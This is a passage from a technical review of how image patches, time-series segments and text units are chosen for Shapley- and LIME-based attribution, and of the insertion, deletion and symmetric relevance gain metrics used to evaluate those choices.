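$$(\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

calculated for the merged region. The last merge joins the final two regions into the whole photograph, and the explanation reads the tree in the opposite direction. Colour is the most important factor. On 100 photographs with 100 runs each, leaving it out reduced the best overlap between the highlighted area and the object by 24%, while leaving out the perimeter reduced it by 4%.

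Rashid and colleagues compared this tree with rectangular splits and other methods on photographs, faces and defective hazelnuts, with limits of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. They report that ShapBPT generally did best and that 100 runs were enough for it to beat most of the other methods. The main exception they report is ResNet-50 on photographs, where rectangles had slightly better insertion scores but worse deletion scores.

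One test in the ShapBPT paper replaces the classifier with a formula that outputs the visible fraction of the object, so the correct explanation is known. ShapBPT beat rectangles at every budget. The paper calls this test fully unbiased, but it suits the method well because the evidence fills the object evenly and ends exactly at its outline. A real classifier may rely on one part of the object, such as a beak, or on the background. The tree has no advantage where the evidence and its surroundings have the same colour. If positive and negative evidence cancel within a region, the region's total is near zero and the software may never split it.

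### Shapes as patches

MorphoSHAP, the method of Prabhakaran and colleagues, replaces patches with shapes taken from light and dark areas. For every brightness level, it finds the connected areas that are darker than that level and those that are at least as bright, and fills in any holes. Any two shapes are either separate or nested. The method drops a shape that overlaps by more than half with those already chosen, then estimates Shapley values by regression. It also labels each shape by size and geometry, which makes it possible to attribute support for a prediction to, for example, a large elongated structure.

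Nesting can give positive scores to pixels that contain no evidence. A pixel stays visible as long as any shape that contains it is present. Suppose all the evidence lies in a small circle inside a larger one. Either circle alone keeps the evidence visible, so this is the earlier "$x_1$ or $x_2$" model, and each circle scores ½. In the summed heatmap, the small circle correctly gets 1, but the empty ring around it gets ½.

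Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with SLIC superpixels and the two kinds of tree on photographs (ImageNet), satellite images (EuroSAT), and images of galaxies (Galaxy10), birds (Waterbirds) and tissue cells (TissueMNIST). Each table cell gives the insertion score (higher is better), then the deletion score (lower is better). The ImageNet results are listed by model because the published averages do not match the mean of the three models' scores. The other rows average all three models.

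| Images | SLIC superpixels | Tree of rectangles | ShapBPT's tree | MorphoSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.749 / 0.227 | 0.869 / 0.301 | 0.802 / 0.182 | 0.881 / 0.131 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0.818 / 0.291 | 0.771 / 0.244 | 0.866 / 0.215 | 0.892 / 0.165 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.663 / 0.195 | 0.741 / 0.179 | 0.733 / 0.131 | 0.845 / 0.097 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.776 / 0.138 | 0.843 / 0.083 | 0.811 / 0.074 | 0.876 / 0.116 |
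| EuroSAT | 0.616 / 0.364 | 0.683 / 0.384 | 0.633 / 0.330 | 0.885 / 0.116 |
| Waterbirds | 0.890 / 0.337 | 0.889 / 0.280 | 0.907 / 0.292 | 0.889 / 0.257 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.445 / 0.157 | 0.552 / 0.143 | 0.452 / 0.139 | 0.820 / 0.144 |

The most informative comparison is between the two trees, because they use the same kind of score and differ only in their borders. ShapBPT's tree has the better deletion score in six of the seven rows, but rectangles have the better insertion score in five. This agrees with the exception that Rashid and colleagues noted for ResNet-50, and the pattern also holds for satellite images and galaxies. Following the image's colours helps to find pixels whose removal damages the prediction. It doesn't reliably help to find pixels that are enough to restore the prediction, perhaps because a rectangle that overlaps an object's edge also shows its outline and some of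 its surroundings.

MorphoSHAP's own lead is harder to interpret, because each method inserts and deletes its own units. If an image has seven shapes and the most important one covers half of it, the first of MorphoSHAP's seven steps restores half the image. A method that ranks pixels would have restored only a seventh of the image after a seventh of its steps. Pixels outside all the shapes also stay visible throughout the Shapley calculation. If the insertion test treats them the same way, it starts with part of the image already visible. A fair comparison would plot every method's curve against the area restored.

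The running times suggest that MorphoSHAP uses few shapes. It took 0.13 seconds per ImageNet photograph, compared with 0.29 for ShapBPT and 0.82 for regression on SLIC superpixels. MorphoSHAP and the superpixel regression could each test up to 1,024 subsets. If each run of the model took equally long in both methods, MorphoSHAP made no more than about 160 runs per photograph. It probably ran out of subsets to test, since seven shapes have only 128.

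### What MorphoSHAP's size levels change

Published accounts conflict on what MorphoSHAP's eight size levels do. One appendix describes them as labels added after the shapes have formed, with no role in generating or filtering them. Another states that moving the boundaries between levels changes the size and number of the shapes tested. The results support the second account, because changing the levels greatly changed both the scores and the running time, which could not happen if the levels were only labels. The times below include computing the insertion and deletion curves.

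| Size levels | Upper limit of the smallest level (share of image) | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, equally spaced | 25% | 0.737 | 0.455 | 1.02 |
| 10, equally spaced | 10% | 0.828 | 0.308 | 1.20 |
| 15, equally spaced | 6.7% | 0.853 | 0.275 | 1.58 |
| 8, default | 1% | 0.875 | 0.244 | 3.09 |
| 8, logarithmic | – | 0.898 | 0.194 | 7.67 |

As the size limit of the smallest level falls from 25% of the image to 1%, both scores improve and the running time triples. Logarithmic spacing, which puts most of the boundaries among the small sizes, continues the trend. The number of levels cannot be the main cause, because the default eight did better than fifteen equally spaced ones. The scores most likely improve because boundaries at small sizes let more small shapes into the calculation. The severe drop with four levels, described earlier, therefore probably reflects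 missing small shapes. If so, MorphoSHAP has the same tradeoff between detail and computation as a square grid.

### Document pages

Superpixels follow colour, which works poorly on a scanned page because almost everything is black on white. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* uses LIME to explain the predictions of a ResNet-50 document classifier for scanned invoices, budgets and forms. It compares two superpixel algorithms with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Consistency in the table is the rank correlation between repeated runs, where 1 means that the regions always come out in the same order.

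| Regions | Insertion | Deletion | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text boxes only | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.933 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.975 |
| Text boxes, with a 4 by 4 grid for the rest | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.843 |
| Text boxes, with a 30 by 10 grid for the rest | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.615 |
| Text boxes, with the rest as one region | 0.179 | 0.359 | 0.875 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.792 |
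| Quickshift superpixels | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.432 |

Text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, and the study concludes that explanations should use regions that match the structure of the page. However, adding everything outside the boxes as one more region cuts the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. This is probably because, with text boxes alone, the rest of the page always stays visible, so the insertion test restores text to a normal white page with its lines and margins intact. With the other schemes, the test starts from a black page. Among the schemes that cover the whole page, the plain 4 by 4 grid has the highest insertion score.

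The schemes also differ in their number of regions. Sixteen squares are easier for LIME to score than dozens of superpixels, and consistency fell as the number of regions rose. The poor results for superpixels therefore reflect both their borders and their number. Quickshift's insertion score is also very low, so its low deletion score does not show that it found the right regions. The classifier may lose confidence whenever black fragments cover part of a page.

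A flaw in the dataset provides stronger evidence for text boxes. Other researchers had shown that classifiers trained on it often rely on identification codes printed on the pages. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. A user looking at the superpixel map would have missed the shortcut in most of these documents.

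Text boxes determined which 15 documents to compare, so this test could not reveal codes that superpixels found and text boxes missed. It does show that badly placed borders can hide a code even when there are many regions. SLIC had at least 71 regions on one of these pages, but they merged the small code with blank paper or divided it among several neighbours, while a text box enclosed it exactly.

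### Vision transformers

The architecture of some models suggests a patch size. A vision transformer, for example, splits an image into squares, usually 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. If the patches match these squares, removing a patch removes whole tokens, whereas removing one from a shifted grid would alter parts of several. A transformer can also run with some of its tokens missing, so a removed patch doesn't need a grey square or any other stand-in. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* describes a version of RISE called Transformer Input Sampling that samples tokens instead of pixels.

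In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between tokens, so the token for a dog's ear soon also contains information about the rest of the head. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) uses these mixed tokens to score patches. The method runs the model on the photograph and on a blank image, then copies the internal values at one patch's position from the photograph run into the blank run, for roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. The resulting class score is the patch's score. The method skips the later layers because their tokens contain more information from the background.

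They found that a single token, the model's own patch, often carries too little information to support a prediction, so their token-based method copies each token's immediate neighbours along with it. On ImageNet, the method had the largest difference between insertion and deletion scores on three of four large transformers, including 30.8 percentage points on ViT-L/16, compared with 16.3 for RISE. On the fourth, DeiT3, a gradient method did better, with 35.8 against 33.3.

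Izadi and colleagues score all patches at once by giving each its own copy of the model's classification token. This takes one ordinary run and one larger run, instead of one run per patch, so merging patches saves much less computation. But the method requires access to the model's internals, and it scores the internal values at each position. Attention has already mixed the tokens by then, so some of the evidence at a position may come from pixels elsewhere in the photograph.

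A transformer's own square patches are not necessarily the best units for explaining it. In the MorphoSHAP comparison, ShapBPT's irregular regions beat rectangles on both scores for ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the only one of the three models for which they did so. Rashid and colleagues also found that their tree gave clearer maps than other methods on two transformers. But Prabhakaran and colleagues found that rectangles had higher insertion scores for the same ViT-B/16 design on galaxies, satellite images and tissue cells. The best patch boundaries seem to depend on the images at least as much as on how the model divides them.

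## Grouping time steps and words

A segment of a sequence is defined by its start and end, so grouping time steps or words means choosing how many cuts to make and where. Text can be cut at phrase and sentence boundaries, but a time series usually has no such boundaries. For time series, equal-length segments have been hard to outperform except with methods that learn which patterns distinguish the classes.

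### Eight ways to cut a time series

Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight segmentation methods. The simplest cuts the series into equal lengths. The other seven look for change points, where the signal starts to behave differently:

- Binary segmentation makes the most significant cut, then repeats the search on each side of it.
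- Bottom-up segmentation starts with many short pieces and merges neighbours.
- ClaSP trains a classifier at each possible cut to see whether it can tell the two sides apart.
- NNSegment cuts where adjacent windows most resemble different parts of the series.
- The remaining three choose cuts by information gain, by the fit of a Gaussian model, and by shifts in the mean after a kernel transformation.

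The series in the five datasets range in length from 150 positions of a hand drawing or pointing a gun to 4,767 brightness readings of a star from NASA's Kepler mission. The other datasets record hand gestures, eye movements and a weightlifting exercise. The researchers explained the predictions of four classifiers: a neural network (ResNet), a random forest, and two faster methods called MiniRocket and QUANT. They estimated Shapley values by sampling, using either zeros or the average training series as the stand-in.

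They evaluated the attribution scores with two metrics. InterpretTime replaces the highest-scored time steps with random or average values and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. AUC Difference subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, taking its replacement values from the average series of the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

In most of the 20 combinations of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation method nor the stand-in made much difference. The stand-in did matter for MiniRocket on the gun and weightlifting data, as did the segmentation method for ResNet on the Kepler data. Equal-length segments generally did as well as the alternatives or better, and finding them takes no computation.

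This is good evidence against paying for change-point detection on data like these, but it is a weak test of whether well-placed cuts can help. Papadeas and colleagues found that, except on the Kepler data, most methods produced segments of similar length. They measured this with normalised entropy. For $n$ segments of lengths $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$ in a series of length $L$, the usual formula is

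$$-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\ell_j}{L}\log\frac{\ell_j}{L},$$

which equals 1 when all the lengths are the same and 0.44 for two segments of 2 and 20 steps. Much of the comparison was therefore between equal segments and nearly equal ones. On the Kepler data, three methods cut very unevenly. They did worse than the rest when InterpretTime inserted random values and better when it inserted the overall mean, so even there the results do not settle which cuts were best.

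### Does the number of segments matter more?

Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments affects the quality of an explanation more than the segmentation method does. Their published results do not establish this, because the paper gives no segment counts for any dataset and none of its comparisons varies the number. The small differences between methods show that the placement of the cuts mattered little, but not what effect more cuts would have.

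The only clue is that ClaSP found a single segment at its default setting, so the researchers changed the setting. A single segment gives every time step the same score, so the number of segments matters at that extreme. The machine-fault signals also make the claim plausible, because the largest patches there merged two components. A direct test would be to explain the same predictions with, say, 5, 10, 20 and 40 equal-length segments.

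The best number of windows probably depends on the data. In *WindowSHAP* (2023), Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues searched for good window lengths on three hospital datasets and settled on 6 windows for 120-hour records, 10 for 48-hour records, and 26 for an hour of readings taken every 10 seconds. They don't report how much worse the other lengths were.

### Dividing a segment's score among its time steps

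Tests that remove individual time steps need a score for each step, but the Shapley calculation gives only one score per segment. The obvious solution is to copy the segment's score to all its steps. If a segment $G$ has $\ell$ steps and a score of $\Phi_G$, the copied scores sum to

$$\sum_{i \in G} \Phi_G = \ell\,\Phi_G,$$

which is $\ell$ times too large. Giving each step $\Phi_G/\ell$ instead makes the sum $\Phi_G$ again, so the total over the whole series stays correct.

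Suppose segment A has 2 steps and a score of 0.3, while segment B has 20 steps and a score of 0.5.

| Segment | Steps | Score | Copied: each step | Copied: total | Divided: each step | Divided: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| B | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

Copying inflates the overall total from 0.8 to 10.6 and ranks B's steps first. Dividing ranks A's steps first. With positive scores, the order reverses whenever B's score is higher than A's by a smaller factor than its length:

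$$1 < \frac{\Phi_B}{\Phi_A} < \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_A} = 10.$$

If B scored more than 3, its steps would come first with or without dividing, and if it scored less than 0.3, A's steps would. When all segments have the same length, dividing never changes the order.

Papadeas and colleagues found that dividing improved their evaluation scores in the vast majority of cases. The gains were largest for the methods and datasets with the most uneven segments, and scores barely changed when segments were equal in length. We should expect this from tests that remove a fixed share of the time steps. Removing two steps can eliminate all of A's contribution of 0.3, but only 0.05 of B's if B's is spread evenly.

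That condition matters because, if B's whole contribution comes from a spike two steps long, the spike should rank first, but dividing puts it behind A. Only a finer segmentation can correct this. Nayebi and colleagues used the same formula two years before Papadeas and colleagues presented the normalisation as new.

### Fixed, sliding and splitting windows

WindowSHAP includes three ways of forming windows. The stationary version divides each variable's record into windows of equal length and estimates a Shapley value for each window. On records with 62 variables and 120 hourly readings, using 10-hour windows reduced the number of features from 7,440 to 744 and cut computing time by 80%.

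Nayebi and colleagues' software estimates Shapley values by regression. With the budget used in the earlier table of run counts, 2,048 samples plus two per feature, grouping would cut the number of samples from 16,928 to 3,536, or by 79%. They describe the saving as exponential, but it is smaller than the tenfold reduction in features, and the fixed 2,048 samples would explain the difference.

The sliding version addresses patterns that straddle a border. At each window position, it treats each variable's values inside the window as one feature and those outside as another. It then gives each time step the average score of the windows that covered it, divided by the window length.

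The dynamic version starts with the whole record as one window. It halves every window whose score exceeds a threshold, recalculates all the scores, and repeats until no score exceeds the threshold or the number of windows reaches a limit. Low-scoring stretches stay in long windows, which saves computation. However, the published rule compares the signed score with the threshold, so it never splits a window that counts strongly against the prediction. It also doesn't split windows in which evidence for and against the prediction cancels. Nayebi and colleagues argue that such cancellation correctly shows that a window is insignificant. The earlier model $5x_1 - 5x_2$ is a counterexample, because it relies on both features even though their joint score is 0.

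On 50 records from each of the three datasets, WindowSHAP generally did as well as or better than scoring every time step separately. A likely reason is that regression is more reliable when it has fewer scores to estimate.

In *TSHAP*, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025) tested all three versions on a problem with a known answer. Each series has 200 steps and contains two stretches of sine wave. A hand-written model adds the two frequencies and compares the sum with a threshold. Their own method, TSHAP, also slides a window and scores each position with SHEP's formula. They call these scores exact because a game between the window and everything else has only two players. Like SHEP's, the scores are not exact for a game among several segments.

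The table shows how well each method recovered the known scores. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional. Precision is the share of highlighted steps that were relevant in the right direction, and recall is the share of the relevant part that the method found. All the fixed and sliding windows were 20 steps long.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall | Seconds for 30 series |
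|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ten equal segments | 0.810 | 0.611 | 0.950 | 0.39 |
| Shapley sampling, ten equal segments | 0.801 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 7.86 |
| WindowSHAP, stationary | 0.802 | 0.614 | 0.946 | 533.99 |
| WindowSHAP, sliding | 0.909 | 0.542 | 0.975 | 9.32 |
| WindowSHAP, dynamic | 0.534 | 0.534 | 0.694 | 55.91 |
| TSHAP, sliding | 0.906 | 0.486 | 0.975 | 5.95 |
| TSHAP, merged regions | 0.900 | 0.952 | 0.780 | 5.95 |

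The three methods that use ten equal segments were almost equally accurate, although the slowest took more than 1,000 times as long as occlusion. Sliding the window improved the similarity much more than changing the formula did. Sliding also lowered precision, because a window that overlaps the wave by one step spreads part of its score over 19 steps outside the wave. TSHAP's second version corrects this by merging neighbouring high-scoring windows into one region and rescoring it. This nearly doubled precision but missed more of the wave.

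Dynamic WindowSHAP did much better when the model predicted the sum of the frequencies instead of a class, with a similarity of about 0.87. The threshold may explain the difference, since Nayebi and colleagues warn that a single threshold does not suit every output.

Sliding windows also had a small advantage on five real datasets. On a faithfulness measure, TSHAP averaged 0.213, sliding WindowSHAP 0.194 and stationary WindowSHAP 0.153. But on one dataset, random scores beat both sliding methods. The faithfulness test also replaces the top-scored steps with zeros, which can themselves be informative to a classifier. Le Nguyen and Ifrim found that classifiers trained on 42 of 49 datasets were more than 95% confident about a series of all zeros.

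When several sensors record at once, a group can also be all the readings from one sensor. *ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms in industrial plants, scores such groups directly. As the recordings grew longer, scoring every reading and adding up the results soon became too slow for real-time use, while scoring whole sensors remained fast enough.

### Segments that follow learned patterns

Change-point methods look for changes in the signal without knowing what distinguishes the classes. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, place the segments with the help of shapelets, short patterns that are typical of particular kinds of series. Their method, ShapeX, has four steps:

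1. Learn a small set of patterns from labelled training data. The training rewards patterns that predict the class, match real stretches of the data and differ from one another.
2. Slide each pattern along the series to be explained and record how well it matches at each time step.
3. Form a segment from the time steps where the match exceeds a threshold.
4. Estimate the segments' Shapley values by running the classifier with different segments present. A straight line between the two ends replaces each removed stretch, which avoids sudden jumps.

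Huang and colleagues tested ShapeX on four artificial datasets and on electrocardiograms (ECGs), where the correct answer was the QRS complex, the sharp spike in each heartbeat. *CoLaX* (Zhang, Frazzetto and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to take account of the whole series, since a spike in heart rate, for example, can be normal during exercise but alarming at rest. It learns a summary of the series and uses it to strengthen or weaken each pattern's match before forming the segments.

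In the table, "overall" is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when every relevant time step ranks above every irrelevant one. TimeX++ is an earlier method that trains a second model to imitate the classifier.

| Method | Artificial data, overall | ECG, overall | ECG, precision | ECG, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.314 | 0.418 | 0.595 | 0.320 |
| TimeX++ | 0.410 | 0.660 | 0.726 | 0.460 |
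| ShapeX, pattern matches only | – | 0.698 | 0.732 | 0.385 |
| ShapeX | 0.685 | 0.723 | 0.840 | 0.696 |
| CoLaX | 0.888 | 0.741 | 0.765 | 0.674 |

CoLaX's lead is large on the artificial data, where the same pattern can be relevant in one series and irrelevant in another. Replacing its series-specific weights with fixed ones reduced the average from 0.888 to 0.637, so adapting to each series matters there. On the ECGs, CoLaX has a slightly better overall score than ShapeX but lower precision and recall.

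The third row of the table makes it unclear what the ECG test measures. This version of ShapeX skips the Shapley calculation and uses the strength of the pattern matches as the scores, yet its overall score is 0.698, close to the full method's 0.723. Most of the agreement with the correct answer therefore comes from patterns learned from the labels, before the method has tested how the classifier responds to any change. The QRS complex is what a cardiologist would look at, but the classifier may rely on something else. Both methods give no score to a stretch that matches none of the learned patterns, so they could miss a classifier's reliance on, for example, an artefact at the end of the recording.

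Huang and colleagues also ran a test that does depend on the classifier. They removed the lowest-scored time steps first and measured how well the classifier still separated the classes. Across 112 datasets, the classifier retained the most performance on average with ShapeX's scores. On two datasets, they also replaced ShapeX's segments with equal-length ones, which worsened the results.

Papadeas and colleagues placed their cuts differently, which may explain why their results seem to contradict this one. Cuts placed at statistical changes did not reliably improve on equal lengths, while cuts placed around patterns that predict the class did, at least on two datasets. Unlike equal segments, learned segments require labelled data and a separate training stage. Huang and colleagues also note that the number of patterns, their length and the matching threshold may need tuning for each dataset.

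### Sentences, phrases and words

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) scores parts of a text by how much they influenced a model's summary or answer. Its method, MExGen, first turns the model's output into a number. If the model's probabilities are available, MExGen uses the average log-probability of the tokens in the original output. Tokens are the words or word fragments that the model processes. Otherwise, MExGen measures how similar the model's output for an altered input is to the original output.

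MExGen scores the sentences, splits the most important ones into phrases or words, and then scores the resulting mix of sentences and smaller units. For an article of 30 sentences with 20 words each, removing one word at a time takes 601 model runs. Scoring the sentences takes 31 runs. Splitting one sentence into words leaves 29 sentences and 20 words to score, which takes another 49 runs, for a total of 80.

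The number of runs also depends on the scoring rule. MExGen offers three rules for which it grows in proportion to the number of units: occlusion, L-SHAP and C-LIME. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over removals of its near neighbours only. C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but it removes only a few units at once and limits the number of altered copies to a multiple of the number of units. With ten copies per unit, the article would take 790 runs instead of 6,000.

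Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these rules with PartitionSHAP, the SHAP library's default for text, which groups tokens into clusters and gives each cluster one score. They allowed PartitionSHAP as many runs as L-SHAP or C-LIME, whichever needed more. The table shows how much the output changed as they removed the highest-scored text, up to 20% of the tokens. Higher numbers are better, but only numbers in the same row are comparable.

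| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| Short news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| Longer news summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Longer news summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Question answering, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

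C-LIME and L-SHAP beat PartitionSHAP in every row, sometimes narrowly. On DistilBart, a small summarization model, even occlusion did much better than PartitionSHAP, which suggests that sentences and phrases are better units there than clusters of tokens. On the much larger Flan-UL2, occlusion did worse than PartitionSHAP, so the choice of units cannot explain all of the advantage of C-LIME and L-SHAP. The comparison changes both the units and the scoring rule, and it does not show how much faithfulness MExGen gains by going from sentences to phrases or words.

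Mixed units also bring back the problem of unequal lengths. A 20-word sentence and a single word can have the same score, but per word the sentence's score is only a twentieth as high. Their ranking in a deletion test can therefore depend on whether the evaluator divides scores by length.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies MExGen with L-SHAP to answers from Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, three open-weight models from 2024. It first scores the sentences of a passage, then scores words only within the top-ranked sentence. This keeps the number of model runs low, but if an answer combines facts from two sentences, the words in one of them get no individual scores.

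Redundancy is a problem here too. If two sentences state the same fact, occlusion can give both a score near 0, and the search may then split a less relevant sentence. L-SHAP can detect the repeated fact only if the two sentences are close enough for it to remove them together. Scoring whole paragraphs first would not help with a long article that states its main point at the beginning and again at the end, because the two statements would still be in different units.

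## How the choice of patch size is validated

The correct attribution scores for a real photograph are unknown, so researchers judge a patch size indirectly. They look at the maps, compare them with labelled objects, remove the highest-scored patches and record the model's output, or check the scores against those of a method that needs more computation. They developed most of these checks to compare attribution methods, and several favour large or small patches for reasons unrelated to the model.

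### Visual inspection and labelled objects

Several patch sizes in the earlier experiments came from looking at a handful of maps. Inspection can reveal that a map is too blurred or noisy to read, but it can't show that a clear map is faithful. The choice of photographs can also change the conclusion. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, make inspection more systematic. They combine four photographs into a mosaic and explain the class of one of them, so the correct quarter is always in the same place. They then sort the maps from best to worst by the share of positive score inside that quarter, and average the maps within each range of the ranking. The averages show typical and worst cases across 2,000 maps per method.

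When an image has a labelled object, Relevance Rank Accuracy provides a numerical check. It is the fraction of the $K$ highest-scored pixels that lie inside the label, where $K$ is the number of pixels the label covers. On average, a random map's score equals the fraction of the image that the label covers.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) applied this measure to five attribution methods and 11 networks. One method swaps the contents of a 16 by 16 pixel patch between images and records the change in performance. On chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the labelled areas average 709 pixels, which is less than three patches and 1.4% of the image. The patch method's accuracy ranged from 0.009 to 0.022, roughly what a random map would get.

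Large patches limit how high this measure can go. Suppose a 709-pixel label touches nine patches, which together contain 2,304 pixels, and the map gives all nine the same top score. If ties break at random, only about 31% of the 709 selected pixels fall inside the label. But coarse patches cannot be the main problem here, because the three methods that score single pixels also reached only 0.014 to 0.033. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may rely on something outside the labelled areas.

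A faithful map of a model that relies on the background should overlap poorly with the object, which limits every overlap measure. High overlap doesn't guarantee that a map is faithful either. *endoExplain* (2026) tested five heatmap methods on 1,000 colonoscopy images. Eigen-CAM's maps overlapped best with the lesions, but deleting the areas they highlighted slightly raised the model's output on average.

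Rao and colleagues get firmer ground truth by altering the network. They process the four photographs of a mosaic separately and give each its own output. The other three photographs cannot affect that output, so any nonzero score on them is certainly wrong. This test can expose a faulty method but can't be used to choose a patch size, because occluding a patch in one of those three photographs leaves the output unchanged whether the patch is 16 or 56 pixels wide. Both sizes pass as long as no patch straddles two photographs.

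*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses artificial birds and removes one body part at a time. This test could show that patches are too large to separate a beak from an eye, but it could not distinguish between two patch sizes that both separate the parts.

### Insertion and deletion scores

The insertion and deletion scores of Petsiuk and colleagues need no labels. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ highest-scored of $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ again be the output when only the features in $S$ are present. The scores are the average outputs

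$$D = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad I = \frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d} v(T_k).$$

As before, a good map has a low $D$ and a high $I$.

As with occlusion, the output can also fall because the altered image looks unnatural. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes part of the fall to isolated pixels rather than to the lost information. This can favour fine maps, which tend to scatter their removals, over coarse maps, which remove compact blocks. In the review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing pixels in the order given by Integrated Gradients reduced the output fastest at first, but the decline then stalled. The review links this pattern to adversarial effects, which it did not find with occlusion.

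On the 172 colonoscopy images with high model outputs, *endoExplain* found that random deletion, used as a control, lowered the output by 1.91 on average, more than any of the five heatmap methods did (0.52 to 1.69). *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise reports that common removal tests often fail to distinguish real maps from random ones.

Researchers also run the tests differently. *FRInGe* (2026) replaces pixels with a local average over a window about a tenth of the image's width, or 23 pixels for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) uses a heavy blur and replaces 1.8% of the pixels per step. In a photograph of that size, this is about 900 pixels, or three and a half patches of 16 by 16, so most steps would end partway through a patch.

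Evaluation settings can determine which attribution method ranks first. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared three methods under 18 combinations of settings common in the literature, made from three step sizes, three replacements for removed pixels and two ways of normalizing the scores. On small chest X-rays, each method came first under some combination. On ImageNet, the plain gradient had the best score in every tabulated comparison but the worst average rank over all 18 combinations. The experiments varied several settings together, so they do not isolate the effect of step size.

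Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under every reasonable combination and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to pick a favourable test, but it multiplies the computation, and somebody still has to decide which combinations are reasonable.

An insertion score is particularly weak evidence of faithfulness when the patch size was chosen to maximize it. Similarly, *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on insertion and deletion, so good scores show that the training worked but are not an independent check. Raw scores from different models are also hard to compare because the models may be calibrated differently, as *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out.

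### The replacement and symmetric relevance gain

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked several attribution methods on 100 ImageNet photographs to measure how much the removal procedure affects the ranking. They used 40 versions of the pixel-flipping test, combining two networks, five ways of replacing removed superpixels, and 25, 100, 500 or 5,000 superpixels per image. Removing the most important superpixels first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23.

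The table shows one of their examples. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) passes the output back through the network layer by layer, and saliency is the plain gradient. Each cell lists the methods from best to worst.

| Replacement | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|
| Content from other training photographs | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients |
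| Content generated by a diffusion model | LRP, saliency, Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients, LRP, saliency |

Integrated Gradients is either first or last, depending on the replacement and the order of removal.

Blücher and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to a random baseline. Let $R$ be the average output when superpixels are removed in random order. Unrealistic replacements lower the output quickly and make $R$ low, while realistic ones keep it high. Because the output lies between 0 and 1, removing the most important superpixels first can beat random removal by at most $R$, and removing the least important first can beat it by at most $1 - R$. Unrealistic replacements therefore make it hard to distinguish good maps from bad ones in the first test, and realistic replacements make it hard in the second.

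Their solution, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), adds the two gains. Removing the least important features first produces the same images as insertion in reverse order, provided the stand-in is the same, so

$$\text{SRG} = (R - D) + (I - R) = I - D.$$

The baseline cancels in SRG, and a random map scores 0 on average. SRG reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 tests to seven, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For LRP, the variance of the score across the tests was 0.0005 with SRG, compared with more than 0.01 with either gain alone. Pihlgren and Främling used SRG to compare grids and superpixels.

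Patch size contributed to the original disagreement. The number of superpixels predicted how far a ranking departed from the most common one about as well as the choice of replacement did. Both correlations were 0.57 when the most important features were removed first. When the least important were removed first, the correlation was 0.53 for the number of superpixels and 0.41 for the replacement. The effect of patch size on the baseline also depends on the replacement. Simple replacements, such as the mean colour, did less damage with large superpixels, whereas methods that fill gaps from the surroundings did less damage with small ones.

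SRG made the rankings much more consistent, but mainly for pixel-level methods. Before each of the 40 tests, Blücher and colleagues averaged the pixel scores within the test's superpixels, so every map had the same granularity as the test. They did not compare maps made with different patch sizes.

Their final benchmark does include patch scores. It uses 25 superpixels for both the occlusion-based explanations and the test.

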